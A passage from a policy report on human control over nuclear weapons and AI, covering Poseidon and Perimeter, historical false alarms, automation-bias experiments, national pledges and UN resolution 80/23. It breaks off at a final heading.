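| **Poseidon** | President Putin announced the weapon in March 2018. In October 2025 he said that Russia had launched one from a submarine and started its nuclear power unit. | Speed, range and warhead; how much it decides for itself; whether anyone can call it back; reports that Russia wants 30 of them |
| **Perimeter** | The Soviet Union built it, and it entered service in 1985. The commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces said in 2011 that it existed and was on duty. | Which sensors it uses; what conditions it checks; how much people decide; how Russia has changed it since |

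Su and colleagues still describe Poseidon's development as "alleged". Russia clearly has a programme, but outsiders cannot confirm that the vehicle can do what Russian officials say.

Estimates of Poseidon's speed vary widely. At 100 kilometres an hour, a vehicle of this kind would need 60 hours to cross 6,000 kilometres of ocean. In that time a war could end, a government could fall, or the leader who gave the order could learn that it rested on a mistake. No one can act on such news after launching a ballistic missile, but they might be able to stop an underwater vehicle if its designers had provided a way to do so.

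The conventional limits would all be useful here. The vehicle could shut down after a fixed number of hours. Its route could avoid other countries' waters and busy shipping lanes, and its software could be unable to change the target. Sending it messages is harder, because ordinary radio waves barely penetrate seawater, and the very low frequencies that do can carry little information. Designers could get round this by copying the old bomber procedure, so that the vehicle would stop at a set point and go on only if it received a coded order.

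A government that wanted the weapon for retaliation would probably reject that arrangement. It would expect an enemy to attack its headquarters first, and a vehicle that stops when it loses contact with headquarters would then fail when it was needed. The owner of a weapon of last resort may therefore see a fail-safe that stops the attack as a fault. This conflict hardly arises for the radar-hunting munition, because the loss of one munition matters little to the commander. Missile submarines deal with the problem by carrying crews, who can receive orders and judge the situation for themselves. That is a strong argument for leaving this task to crewed submarines.

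### Perimeter and other standing orders

Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from former Soviet officers, above all Valery Yarynich, who worked on the system. In his account, the leadership would activate it during a crisis. If its sensors then detected signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the system could not communicate with the general staff, authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could then launch rockets that would fly over the country broadcasting orders to the surviving missiles.

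On this account, Perimeter was not fully automatic, despite its nickname, "Dead Hand". Soviet designers reportedly considered a version without the officers, but the leadership reportedly rejected it. Nobody outside Russia can say with confidence how the system works today. General Sergei Karakaev, who confirmed its existence in 2011, still commanded the missile forces in December 2024, when he said that nuclear weapons need "constant human attention".

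Activating Perimeter resembles launching the munition. Leaders make a judgement, and the system then waits for conditions that match its instructions. The judgement can go out of date in the same way. Leaders might activate the system on the first night of a crisis and forget about it as tension eased. A time limit would fit well here, with the activation lapsing after, say, twelve hours unless leaders renewed it.

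The system's treatment of silence is more troubling. Bomber crews under the old American procedure turned back if they heard nothing, and a well-designed munition ditches when its time runs out. In Yarynich's account, however, silence from the general staff was one of the conditions for passing on launch authority. The ability to interrupt the system would therefore fail when communications failed, which is when the system was supposed to act. The officers in the bunker would still be in the loop, but they would know little beyond the sensor readings.

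Yarynich nevertheless thought that Perimeter made nuclear war less likely. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could activate the system and wait instead of launching on warning, confident that somebody would retaliate if he died. This is a serious argument, but it brings the two kinds of time limit into conflict. The system gives the leader more time to decide because his decision to activate it stays in force after he can no longer revise it. Activating the system only briefly and keeping people at the end of the chain would preserve much of the benefit, but the leader would still be trusting sensors that had never detected a nuclear attack.

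Britain has a standing arrangement that relies on letters rather than sensors. Each new prime minister writes to the commanders of the missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. One person makes the original judgement and another carries it out. Yet the judgement may be several years old, and the prime minister made it without knowing who the enemy would be or how the war would begin. A government could limit duration here too by asking the prime minister to review the letters every year or at the start of any serious crisis.

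### The Block Nuclear Launch bill

In April 2023, Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues from both parties introduced a bill in the US House to prevent autonomous nuclear launch, and Senator Ed Markey followed in the Senate. According to the Lobby News' *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023), the bill would bar federal spending on using an autonomous weapons system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for such a launch, unless the system is under meaningful human control.

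The bill defined meaningful human control as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, location and manner of use. This gave the phrase a legal definition, which the CCW talks had never done, and included two of the conventional limits. The definition would suit a weapon like Poseidon, or an American version of Perimeter in which a machine chose the moment of launch, but it would not address the ten-minute deadline. A president who woke to a false warning and ordered a launch two minutes later would still have controlled the target, time, location and manner of use.

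The bill never became law. The House referred it to committees the day it was introduced, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct (*Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023).

Its central idea returned in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, finished on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit the use of autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This is simpler than the 2023 rule because it has no exception for systems under meaningful human control, and narrower because it leaves out targeting. On 2 June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons,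 but the committee did not adopt it.

The same draft would require autonomous weapons to have a means of intervention or termination and a fail-safe that allows manual control. If the United States built an autonomous nuclear vehicle, those rules could be as important as the ban on launch decisions, because a person might decide to launch it and then have days to change their mind. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House had passed its version of the defence bill by mid-October 2026, while the Senate's had passed only in committee. The two chambers still had to agree on a common text, so the prohibition was not yet law.

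## Control over what leaders are told: warning and decision support

A ban on AI launch decisions would still allow a president to rely on AI for warning of incoming missiles. Delegates to the autonomous weapons talks are trying to keep people in control of selecting and attacking targets. With nuclear weapons, planners have usually chosen the targets long before a crisis and a person gives the launch order, so machines mainly influence whether that person believes an attack is happening.

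Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, call this influence a blind spot in international regulation. Governments have focused on battlefield AI and have seldom discussed AI that informs the decision to go to war. They suggest this is partly because advice seems harmless compared with a weapon. The same software may also have civilian uses, and governments use it in secret deliberations that they do not want outsiders to regulate. The target-review rule that American and Russian diplomats removed from the CCW report addressed a related issue, but it covered only the choice of targets, so it would not have applied to a false report of an attack.

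### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979 a technician at NORAD mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated a large Soviet attack. The warning system was designed in a way that sent the simulation widely through the US nuclear command network, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert and that the emergency command aircraft, known as the "doomsday plane", took off. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that staff checked the radars and satellites directly, found no sign of an attack and cancelled the alert. Relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm at the time, and some people had doubted the warning from the start.

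Seven months later, on 3 June 1980, a computer chip failed. NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages to the command posts to show that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The faulty chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos, and the displays showed two missiles, then 200. Missile crews received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. But the numbers changed erratically, as they never would in a real attack, and the sensors had detected nothing. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

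GAO, the US Congress's audit office, told a committee in 1985 that the chip had cost 46 cents and that lax test procedures were also to blame. Fixing the chip, the procedures and the test facilities cost more than $16 million. GAO's 1981 report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* had already described a computer upgrade programme that began in 1966 and was still unfinished, over budget and short of the performance NORAD needed.

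During one of these alarms, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to tell him that the Soviet Union had launched a massive attack. He was about to call President Carter when he learned that the warning was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the incident to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980.

Officials disagreed about how dangerous the false alarms were. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote to Carter in 1980 that the automated parts of the system might occasionally produce misleading indications. According to Time, he added that there was no chance of anyone taking an irretrievable step because of ambiguous computer information. GAO later said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both may be right, since there is no public evidence that anyone came close to ordering a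 launch, but the alerts were themselves actions that the other side could notice and misread. The Soviet leadership complained to Washington about the 1979 alarm.

In the best-known false alarm, on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles with the highest level of confidence. A siren sounded and a large red screen flashed the words "launch" and "missile strike", according to Horowitz and colleagues. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new satellites. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently registered on the satellites as rocket exhaust.

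Petrov's case is a weak model for a standard of control, though people often cite it as proof that humans must stay in the loop. He reported a malfunction before ground radars could confirm or rule out an attack, though he thought the odds of a real one were about even. His reasoning would also have failed against a real attack with a few missiles aimed at Moscow. The American staff in 1979 had a better basis for their decision because they could check evidence independent of the computer that had raised the alarm.

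In both American cases the sensors worked properly. The errors arose in the computers between the sensors and the commanders, which is also where governments are most likely to put AI that sorts and summarises warning data.

### Two kinds of sensor and one program

Two independent kinds of sensor protect against false alarms because they seldom fail in the same way at the same time. Sunlight on clouds can trigger a false alarm from an infrared satellite but does not affect radar. A flock of birds or a faulty transmitter may cause a false radar warning but does not give off the rocket-like heat that an infrared satellite detects.

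The next table uses invented figures to show how much this can help. It assumes that each sensor gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, misses 1% of attacks, and fails independently of the other.

| Rule for declaring an attack | False alarms | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor is enough, and there is only one | 1 day in 1,000 | 1% |
| Either of two sensors is enough | About 2 days in 1,000 | 0.01% |
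| Both sensors must agree | 1 day in 1,000,000 | About 2% |
| Both must agree, but one program reads them and invents an attack on 1 day in 10,000 | About 1 day in 9,900 | About 2% |

If both sensors must agree, a false alarm occurs about once in 2,700 years, compared with about once in 27 years with the shared program. The program in the last row is ten times less prone to false alarms than either sensor, but it causes almost all the false alarms in that setup because nothing independent checks its output.

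Saltini reports that nuclear-armed states see a role for AI in creating a real-time picture from many sensors. A single system that merged satellite and radar data could become the shared program in the table. It could also make the sensors less independent through its training. If it were trained on recordings in which radar nearly always confirmed what the satellites had seen, it might count a faint or doubtful radar return as confirmation whenever a satellite had reported a launch. The radar would then add little evidence of its own, and an officer who saw only "attack, 97% confidence" could not tell that nearly all of this confidence came from the satellites. An intruder would also need to corrupt only one program, instead of two separate systems, to fake an attack.

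Merging the data has advantages. A program that compared each warning with the raw sensor data could have flagged the 1979 alarm within seconds, since no sensor had reported anything. Crews are also bad at watching many screens at once. The danger is that the merged picture will replace the separate ones. If crews can still see what each sensor detected, and if different software processes each feed, they can treat the merged result as a third assessment and reject it if necessary.

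### Extending meaningful human control to advice

In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue that software that only gives advice also needs meaningful human control. With autonomous weapons, a person is involved partly to catch the machine's mistakes. A person using a decision-support system is also meant to catch its mistakes, but cannot do so without the time and means to check its advice.

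The main nuclear example Amoroso and colleagues discuss is AI that detects missile launches. Its supporters expect it to process sensor data faster and so leave leaders more time, but Amoroso and colleagues doubt this. Good test results show how often the software is right on average, not whether it is right about a particular alert. Researchers have also found that small changes to an image can cause AI to make mistakes that no person would make, and people often cannot find out why the software reached its conclusion. Because a single mistake could start a nuclear war, crews would have to check every alert, which might take more time than the software had saved.

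The time spent checking AI's output should count against the time it saves, as this argument holds, but the argument needs two corrections. Crews already have to check their current software, as the alarms of 1979 and 1980 show, so only the additional checking that AI requires should count. Some of the checking can also take place while everybody waits for the missile to come into a radar's view, and then it doesn't reduce the leader's time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues are still probably right that faster detection gives leaders little useful time, but the main reason is the wait for radar confirmation, which software cannot shorten.

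They also call the shortage of time in nuclear warning "inherent", whereas they think commanders created it in Gaza. The Israeli magazine +972 reported that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by a program called Lavender. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports of such haste are probably incorrect, and that Israel's use of the program reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. Either way, the contrast with nuclear warning is too sharp, because governments that plan to launch before an attack lands create part of the time pressure themselves.

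Amoroso and colleagues propose a requirement adapted from the ICRC's position on autonomous weapons. Under it, decision-makers must be able to judge whether the system's perceptions are true, form a considered view of its recommendations, foresee the likely effects of acting on them, and filter the information it provides. To make this possible, they call for a clear division of responsibility, systems designed around the limits of human attention, and training users to question the output.

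No president could meet the first part of this requirement personally, because a leader woken four minutes earlier cannot judge whether a satellite has detected a rocket or a reflection. The requirement makes more sense if it applies to the whole chain of people. Warning officers would judge whether the detection is real, advisers would judge what the other government might intend, and the leader would learn how much each of them had been able to check. The division of responsibility therefore matters more in nuclear warning than Amoroso and colleagues suggest, because the person with the authority to act is almost never the person who can test the evidence.

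Erskine and Miller add that there may be several chains, because the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which often compete, and each may develop its own AI tools. A president might receive conflicting assessments from systems that nobody in the room fully understands. They see this as another source of confusion, which it could be in a ten-minute crisis. But disagreement between systems is also useful information, just as it is useful to know that radar has detected nothing when a satellite reports an attack. It would be worse if all 18 organisations bought the same commercial model and then appeared to confirm one another.

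Amoroso and colleagues raise the problem of "putative" self-defence, in which a state uses force because it sincerely but wrongly believes that it is under attack. Lawyers have discussed this mostly in connection with cyberattacks and have not settled whether an honest mistake can justify the response. If it can, a government would have less legal reason to check whether its warning software was trustworthy, unless the law also required the mistake to be reasonable.

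### Experiments on automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily people take advice from AI in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. Whether the advice was right varied at random.

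Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for people with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. People who had done well in the practice rounds were also less likely to switch.

The curve shows which participants were most open to persuasion by the AI, but they may not be the ones it misled most often. A participant who was wrong at first and switched after correct advice did the right thing, so switching is not the same as automation bias.

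To study the mistakes directly, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants in the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the other group. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues classify this as "algorithm aversion", the tendency to distrust a machine's output even when it is reliable.

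These percentages are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, and after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the estimates are 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group. The 45% probably overstates distrust, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The comparison uses 516 cadet trials, about as many as there were easier rounds with AI advice of any kind (236 cadets, five rounds each, 44% of them with AI advice). If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer may count as having rejected correct advice.

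The gap between the groups suggests, but does not prove, that military education helps. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the survey three years after the comparison group, when AI had become much more familiar. They were also better at the task, with 77% correct in the practice rounds compared with 52%. The statistical model adjusts for that difference in skill but not for every other difference between the groups.

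Nuclear warning crews differ from both groups. They work in teams, have minutes instead of seconds, and can telephone a radar station. Air and Space Forces Magazine's *The Big Hole in NORAD*, from late in the Cold War, says the US warning centre received information on up to 600 real launches a year. This gives crews far more practice than a survey respondent gets in 15 rounds, though none of those launches was part of a nuclear attack on the United States.

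Long experience with a reliable machine can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Crews would tend to stop questioning warning software that had been right every day for ten years. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and every nuclear warning system will be described that way.

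Trained crews have made fatal errors both by trusting a machine's output and by rejecting it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, operators of the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The operators had the final say on firing, but they believed the system's false identification. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question", according to Horowitz and colleagues. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Training people to distrust machines would have made the Vincennes error more likely.

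Operators' incentives matter as well as their training. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who wrongly overrides the software will be blamed personally, whereas one who follows it can blame the machine. The incentive to follow the software is even stronger in nuclear warning, because an officer who dismisses a real attack may be responsible for the loss of the country's missiles. Petrov, who correctly dismissed a false alarm, received a reprimand for failing to keep his log during it.

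The experiments may apply better to leaders than to crews. A president may use AI often without knowing how warning software fails, which is roughly the moderate level of knowledge at which Horowitz and Kahn found people most willing to switch their answers. But their participants were identifying aircraft in an online survey, and nobody has measured how a head of government weighs a machine's report against the prospect of killing millions of people.

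### The case for better software

Governments may still have good reason to replace the software they have. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from old and badly managed computers, and the one in 1983 came from satellites that registered sunlight as a rocket. Horowitz and colleagues note that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, and argue that careful use in nuclear operations could reduce accidents and give leaders more time. Machine learning is good at finding patterns in images, so it might well recognise a reflection that older software would report as a launch. As sensors produce more data, crews will need some kind of program to sort it, and a poor one would also mislead them.

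AI could add more time for decisions before a launch than after it. If software that analyses satellite images detected unusual activity at a missile base six hours before a launch, analysts could examine the images themselves and diplomats could ask what was going on. There would be time for the checking that Amoroso and colleagues worry about. But preparations are ambiguous, and a government that saw its enemy fuelling missiles might strike first when the enemy was only holding an exercise or taking precautions.

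Many officials are also more afraid of missing an attack than of a false alarm. Su and colleagues report that states fear failing to detect fast, precise or stealthy weapons, and that this fear could lead them to adopt AI more widely and quickly. Any warning system involves a trade-off between the two errors. In the earlier table, requiring both sensors to agree made false alarms a thousand times rarer than with one sensor but doubled the share of missed attacks. Better software can reduce both errors, but somebody must still decide how much evidence is enough to report an attack.

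That decision should depend on whether the country could retaliate after an attack. A state with submarines at sea can demand strong evidence, while one that expects to lose all its weapons in a first strike will be tempted to accept weaker evidence. Horowitz and colleagues expect the states least confident of surviving an attack to take the greatest risks with automation. These states would probably be safer with weapons that are harder to destroy than with more sensitive software.

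A program that reduces false alarms can also hide a real attack. If software that vets possible launches dismissed a real one, the crew might never know about it. The experiments did not test this kind of error, since participants could not correct an answer when the adviser was silent. It would be safer to let the software attach a note such as "probably a reflection" to a detection but never remove the detection from the crew's screen.

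Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that algorithms may give commanders under pressure menus of options that leave out more creative solutions. Menus prepared by staff officers also leave things out, but a president can ask an officer why an option is missing, and the officer can find out. Someone would have to check in peacetime that an algorithm never drops options such as waiting, telephoning the other leader or doing nothing.

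### Restating the controls

Most of the measures that users can apply to an autonomous weapon have an equivalent for software that supplies information.

| Control on an autonomous weapon | Equivalent for warning and advice |
|---|---|
| Restrict the types of target | Restrict the task: the software may detect and track rockets, but not recommend a launch |
| Limit how long the weapon operates | Let each warning lapse after a few minutes unless new sensor data renew it |
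| Keep civilians out of the area | Keep tests and training material off the computers that send live warnings |
| Supervise the weapon | Give crews separate access to satellite and radar data, without going through the program that merges them |
| Abort the attack | Send a cancellation to everyone who received the warning, and confirm that it arrived |
| Include a fail-safe | Treat a fault, or a disagreement between sensors, as "unconfirmed" and never as an attack |

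Restricting the task is probably the most useful of these. Saltini finds that AI is most beneficial in narrow functions with backup systems and human oversight. Detecting a rocket is such a function because a second sensor can confirm the detection, but no instrument can confirm an estimate of whether another government intends to attack. If governments use AI to estimate intent at all, they should keep its estimates separate from the sensor reports, so that a guess about motives does not make a doubtful detection look certain.

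The fail-safe, which treats a warning as "unconfirmed" when sensors disagree, has the most serious drawback, because an enemy who knew the rule could jam the radars before attacking. A government could accept this rule only if its forces would survive an attack it had failed to confirm.

The standard of judgement suited to the context also has an equivalent in nuclear warning, but it requires a procedure instead of a software setting. Warning officers could record their own assessment before they see the program's, which would make it harder for them to mistake its conclusion for their own. The officer who briefs the leader could then say separately what the sensors detected, what the software inferred and what the crew concluded. "Two satellites have detected heat from five rockets, the software classifies it as an attack, and the radars have detected nothing yet" takes only a few seconds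 longer to say than "we are under attack", and it lets a president know to wait for radar data.

The limit on scale is much harder to restate for warnings. A munition with a small warhead can do only limited harm if it hits the wrong target, but nothing about a false warning limits the response to it. At best, a government can restrict what its forces do before a warning is confirmed. For example, bomber crews might board their aircraft but stay on the ground, to alarm the other side less while someone calls the radar station to check.

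## What states have promised about human control of nuclear weapons

No treaty requires governments to build such controls into their warning systems. Nuclear-armed states have instead made political promises that humans will stay in control, most only a sentence long. The Arms Control Association's July 2026 list includes promises from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. Some promises cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover the warnings before it and the orders after it.

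### What each promise covers

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in November 2024, two months before Biden left office. This is the narrowest of the promises and the only one that two rivals made together.

In February 2026, India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". This may be slightly broader than a promise about use, since decisions "regarding" nuclear weapons could include putting forces on alert. Pakistan has said that it supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and wants all nuclear-armed states to endorse the principle. It described this as a promise other states had already made, but none of the other promises on the list includes the word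 "meaningful". A leader who approved a computer's recommendation without thinking would satisfy the Biden and Xi wording but might not satisfy Pakistan's.

In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress said that AI must not undermine the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. People must act to carry out the order after the President has decided, but the sentence does not cover the information behind the decision.

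In August 2022, in the same paper where they promised leaders "sufficient time", France, Britain and the United States promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. This covers steps both before and after the decision. The wording reappeared in the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit in South Korea on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM), which described such control as "especially crucial". Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States endorsed the Blueprint, so Pakistan has accepted a broader commitment than the one in its own statement.

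The United States has since worded its commitment in two ways. In October 2025 it joined France and Britain in repeating the 2022 wording. In its 2026 report to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), it promised to retain "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions", but left out the 2022 reference to all critical actions. France, in its report to the same conference, simply recalled the 2022 commitment.

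Russia stated in its report to the conference that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation). It added that the country's highest military and political leaders exercise strict oversight. The statement covers nuclear weapons broadly, but a "decisive role" could mean a person at every step or only at the last one. Russia has opposed very similar terms in the autonomous weapons talks because they have no settled meaning.

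China's arms control white paper of November 2025 called for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. This is an odd purpose for a nuclear pledge because it would not stop a leader from ordering a strike in response to a false alarm, which the leader is authorised to do. Britain's earlier promise of "human political control" also refers to the weapons and does not mention the warning that reaches the prime minister.

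The practical differences are easier to see with three imaginary systems. The table shows whether each one would break the promise.

| Promise | Software decides to launch | A leader decides, and software fires the missiles without crews | A leader decides because of a warning that nobody checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi (2024) | Yes | No | No |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act | Probably, since it assumes that the president decides | Yes | No |
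| French, British and US paper (2022), REAIM Blueprint (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US report to the NPT conference (2026) | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Russian report to the NPT conference (2026) | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

The American report is unclear in the last two columns because one person anywhere in the process might be enough to count as a human in the loop. An officer who transmitted the order would count even if no crew turned a key.

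All these promises would rule out a machine that starts a nuclear war by itself, which no government says it wants. Only the 2022 wording clearly covers a warning that no one has checked. But under that wording, as under the American Nuclear Posture Review, a state could keep its promise even if the officer who passes on a warning does not understand it.

What the promise covers also depends on what counts as "critical", which each government decides for itself. Software that removes doubtful detections from a crew's screen can determine whether a leader hears of an attack, but a ministry could still classify it as routine data processing and leave it outside the promise.

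Outsiders cannot check whether a government is keeping these promises, because the systems are secret. The promises may still be useful inside a government, where an official who opposes automating part of the launch process can point out that the country has publicly ruled it out. This argument works best when the promise is worded specifically. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear-armed states are not discussing how to put the principle into practice or enforce it. The association's July 2026 list includes several national reports to the NPT conference but no joint commitment from the conference itself.

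### Resolution 80/23

In July 2025 Mexico began consulting other governments on a General Assembly resolution that would turn these separate promises into a common expectation. The other original sponsors were Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta (United Nations, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). All six countries belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, often called the ban treaty, which forbids its members to use or possess nuclear weapons.

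The UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025. Its first operative paragraph demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The second urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" this, and to confirm that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to tell relevant international forums how they are implementing the policies, as far as national security allows.

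The third paragraph calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and the fourth puts the subject on the provisional agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so "demands" expresses a strong political view but creates no legal duty.

The resolution covers more than most of the national promises because it applies to whole systems, whether or not a particular action is critical to a decision. In the preamble, the Assembly also expressed concern about "induced distortions in decision-making environments" and shorter response times, through which bad advice could mislead a leader. But NC3 has no standard scope and the resolution never mentions early warning, so a government that regarded early warning as a separate system could let software run it unsupervised and still claim to comply.

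The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six nuclear-armed states voted against (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, North Korea and Israel), as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Pakistan, India and China abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. France and Britain opposed the text even though its preamble takes note of their own promise and quotes it.

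### Why states that affirm human control withheld their votes

France explained the vote on behalf of itself, the United Kingdom and the United States on 31 October 2025, just after the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft. Their *Explanation of vote* (2025) gives one reason, that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The three governments then repeated their 2022 commitment.

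They had a minor point. The preamble mentions benefits of AI for nuclear disarmament, such as better verification, but none for operating nuclear forces more safely. The text could have acknowledged that a program that correctly identified a reflection could prevent a war. However, it does not prohibit such a program as long as humans control the systems that contain it.

Other governments made the same complaint but voted differently. Australia's delegate wanted a more balanced draft that covered the opportunities more fully, but supported it because it sent a signal about human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland also voted in favour, but regretted that the text did not explain better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to UN Transcripts' *First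 Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained because it was concerned about the balance between risks and opportunities.

The complaint about balance therefore seems unlikely to fully explain the no votes. Two features of the resolution may have mattered more, although the French statement mentions neither. The resolution covers entire command systems, while the three governments had promised control only of critical actions, and it asks them to publish policies that put the principle into practice. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that nuclear-armed states opposed the text because even a non-binding resolution can create expectations about their conduct.

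A vote on a second resolution, about military AI in general, supports this reading for France and Britain. Only five states opposed it, and France and Britain were not among them, so they do not object to the UN discussing military AI as such. The United States did vote against it, and *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes its delegation's fear of a regime for "centralized control over a critical technology". The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, so its opposition to the nuclear text may partly reflect a broader change in its attitude to international rules on AI.

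Russia called the nuclear resolution premature. Its delegate argued that states had not yet agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, and that any commitment made before they agreed would be speculative and open to many interpretations. He also said such sensitive matters belonged in wider talks on strategic stability, mainly among states with nuclear weapons.

The first argument is partly fair, since the table above shows how much the wording can change. But the resolution calls for common understandings, which is how states would arrive at definitions. Russia also later told the NPT conference that human judgement plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces, without defining that phrase either. The nuclear-armed states are not discussing the subject, which weakens the case for leaving it to them.

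India and Pakistan said that humans should decide on nuclear use, and both abstained. India's delegate thought that AI could improve nuclear command systems, warned against stigmatising a whole technology, and said that the concepts needed more discussion.

Pakistan's objection was more specific. Its delegate says in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025) that the risks go beyond NC3, because decision-support tools and fully autonomous systems can cause escalation in regions where nuclear weapons exist. This gap is real, because if software misread a conventional attack and persuaded a government to escalate, nuclear use could follow even if the nuclear command system worked perfectly. Yet Pakistan also complained that the resolution overlooked differences in how much states reveal about their command systems. Meeting the first objection would have made the second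 harder to meet, since a wider resolution would normally require states to reveal more.

Mennesson and Harjani report that China abstained for reasons similar to those of the other nuclear-armed states. Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution without explaining why. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists the delegations that spoke on the draft, and neither is among them.

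Some supporters thought the text too weak. Egypt's delegate regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition to reach agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states had "still elected to turn their back". Mexico had assured the committee that the draft would cost nothing and create no new process or mechanism. Those concessions probably helped win over states that might otherwise have abstained, but no state that would have to change its behaviour voted for the text.

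Switzerland's delegate mainly criticised the resolution for not taking account of what is specific to human control in the nuclear field, and for not making clear how the follow-up work should proceed. The phrase "human control and oversight" could apply equally well to a drone or a power station. A government that wanted to comply would still have to work out whether an officer needs to see the raw satellite data, how long a leader should have to decide, and who must be able to cancel a warning.

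States also disagreed about whether to continue the discussion. When the Assembly voted separately on the paragraph that put the subject on the 2026 agenda, 8 states opposed it and 44 abstained. Pakistan had voted for that paragraph in the committee, so at least one nuclear-armed state wanted the discussion to continue. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian research institute ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious move still limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

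### Does human control make nuclear use acceptable?

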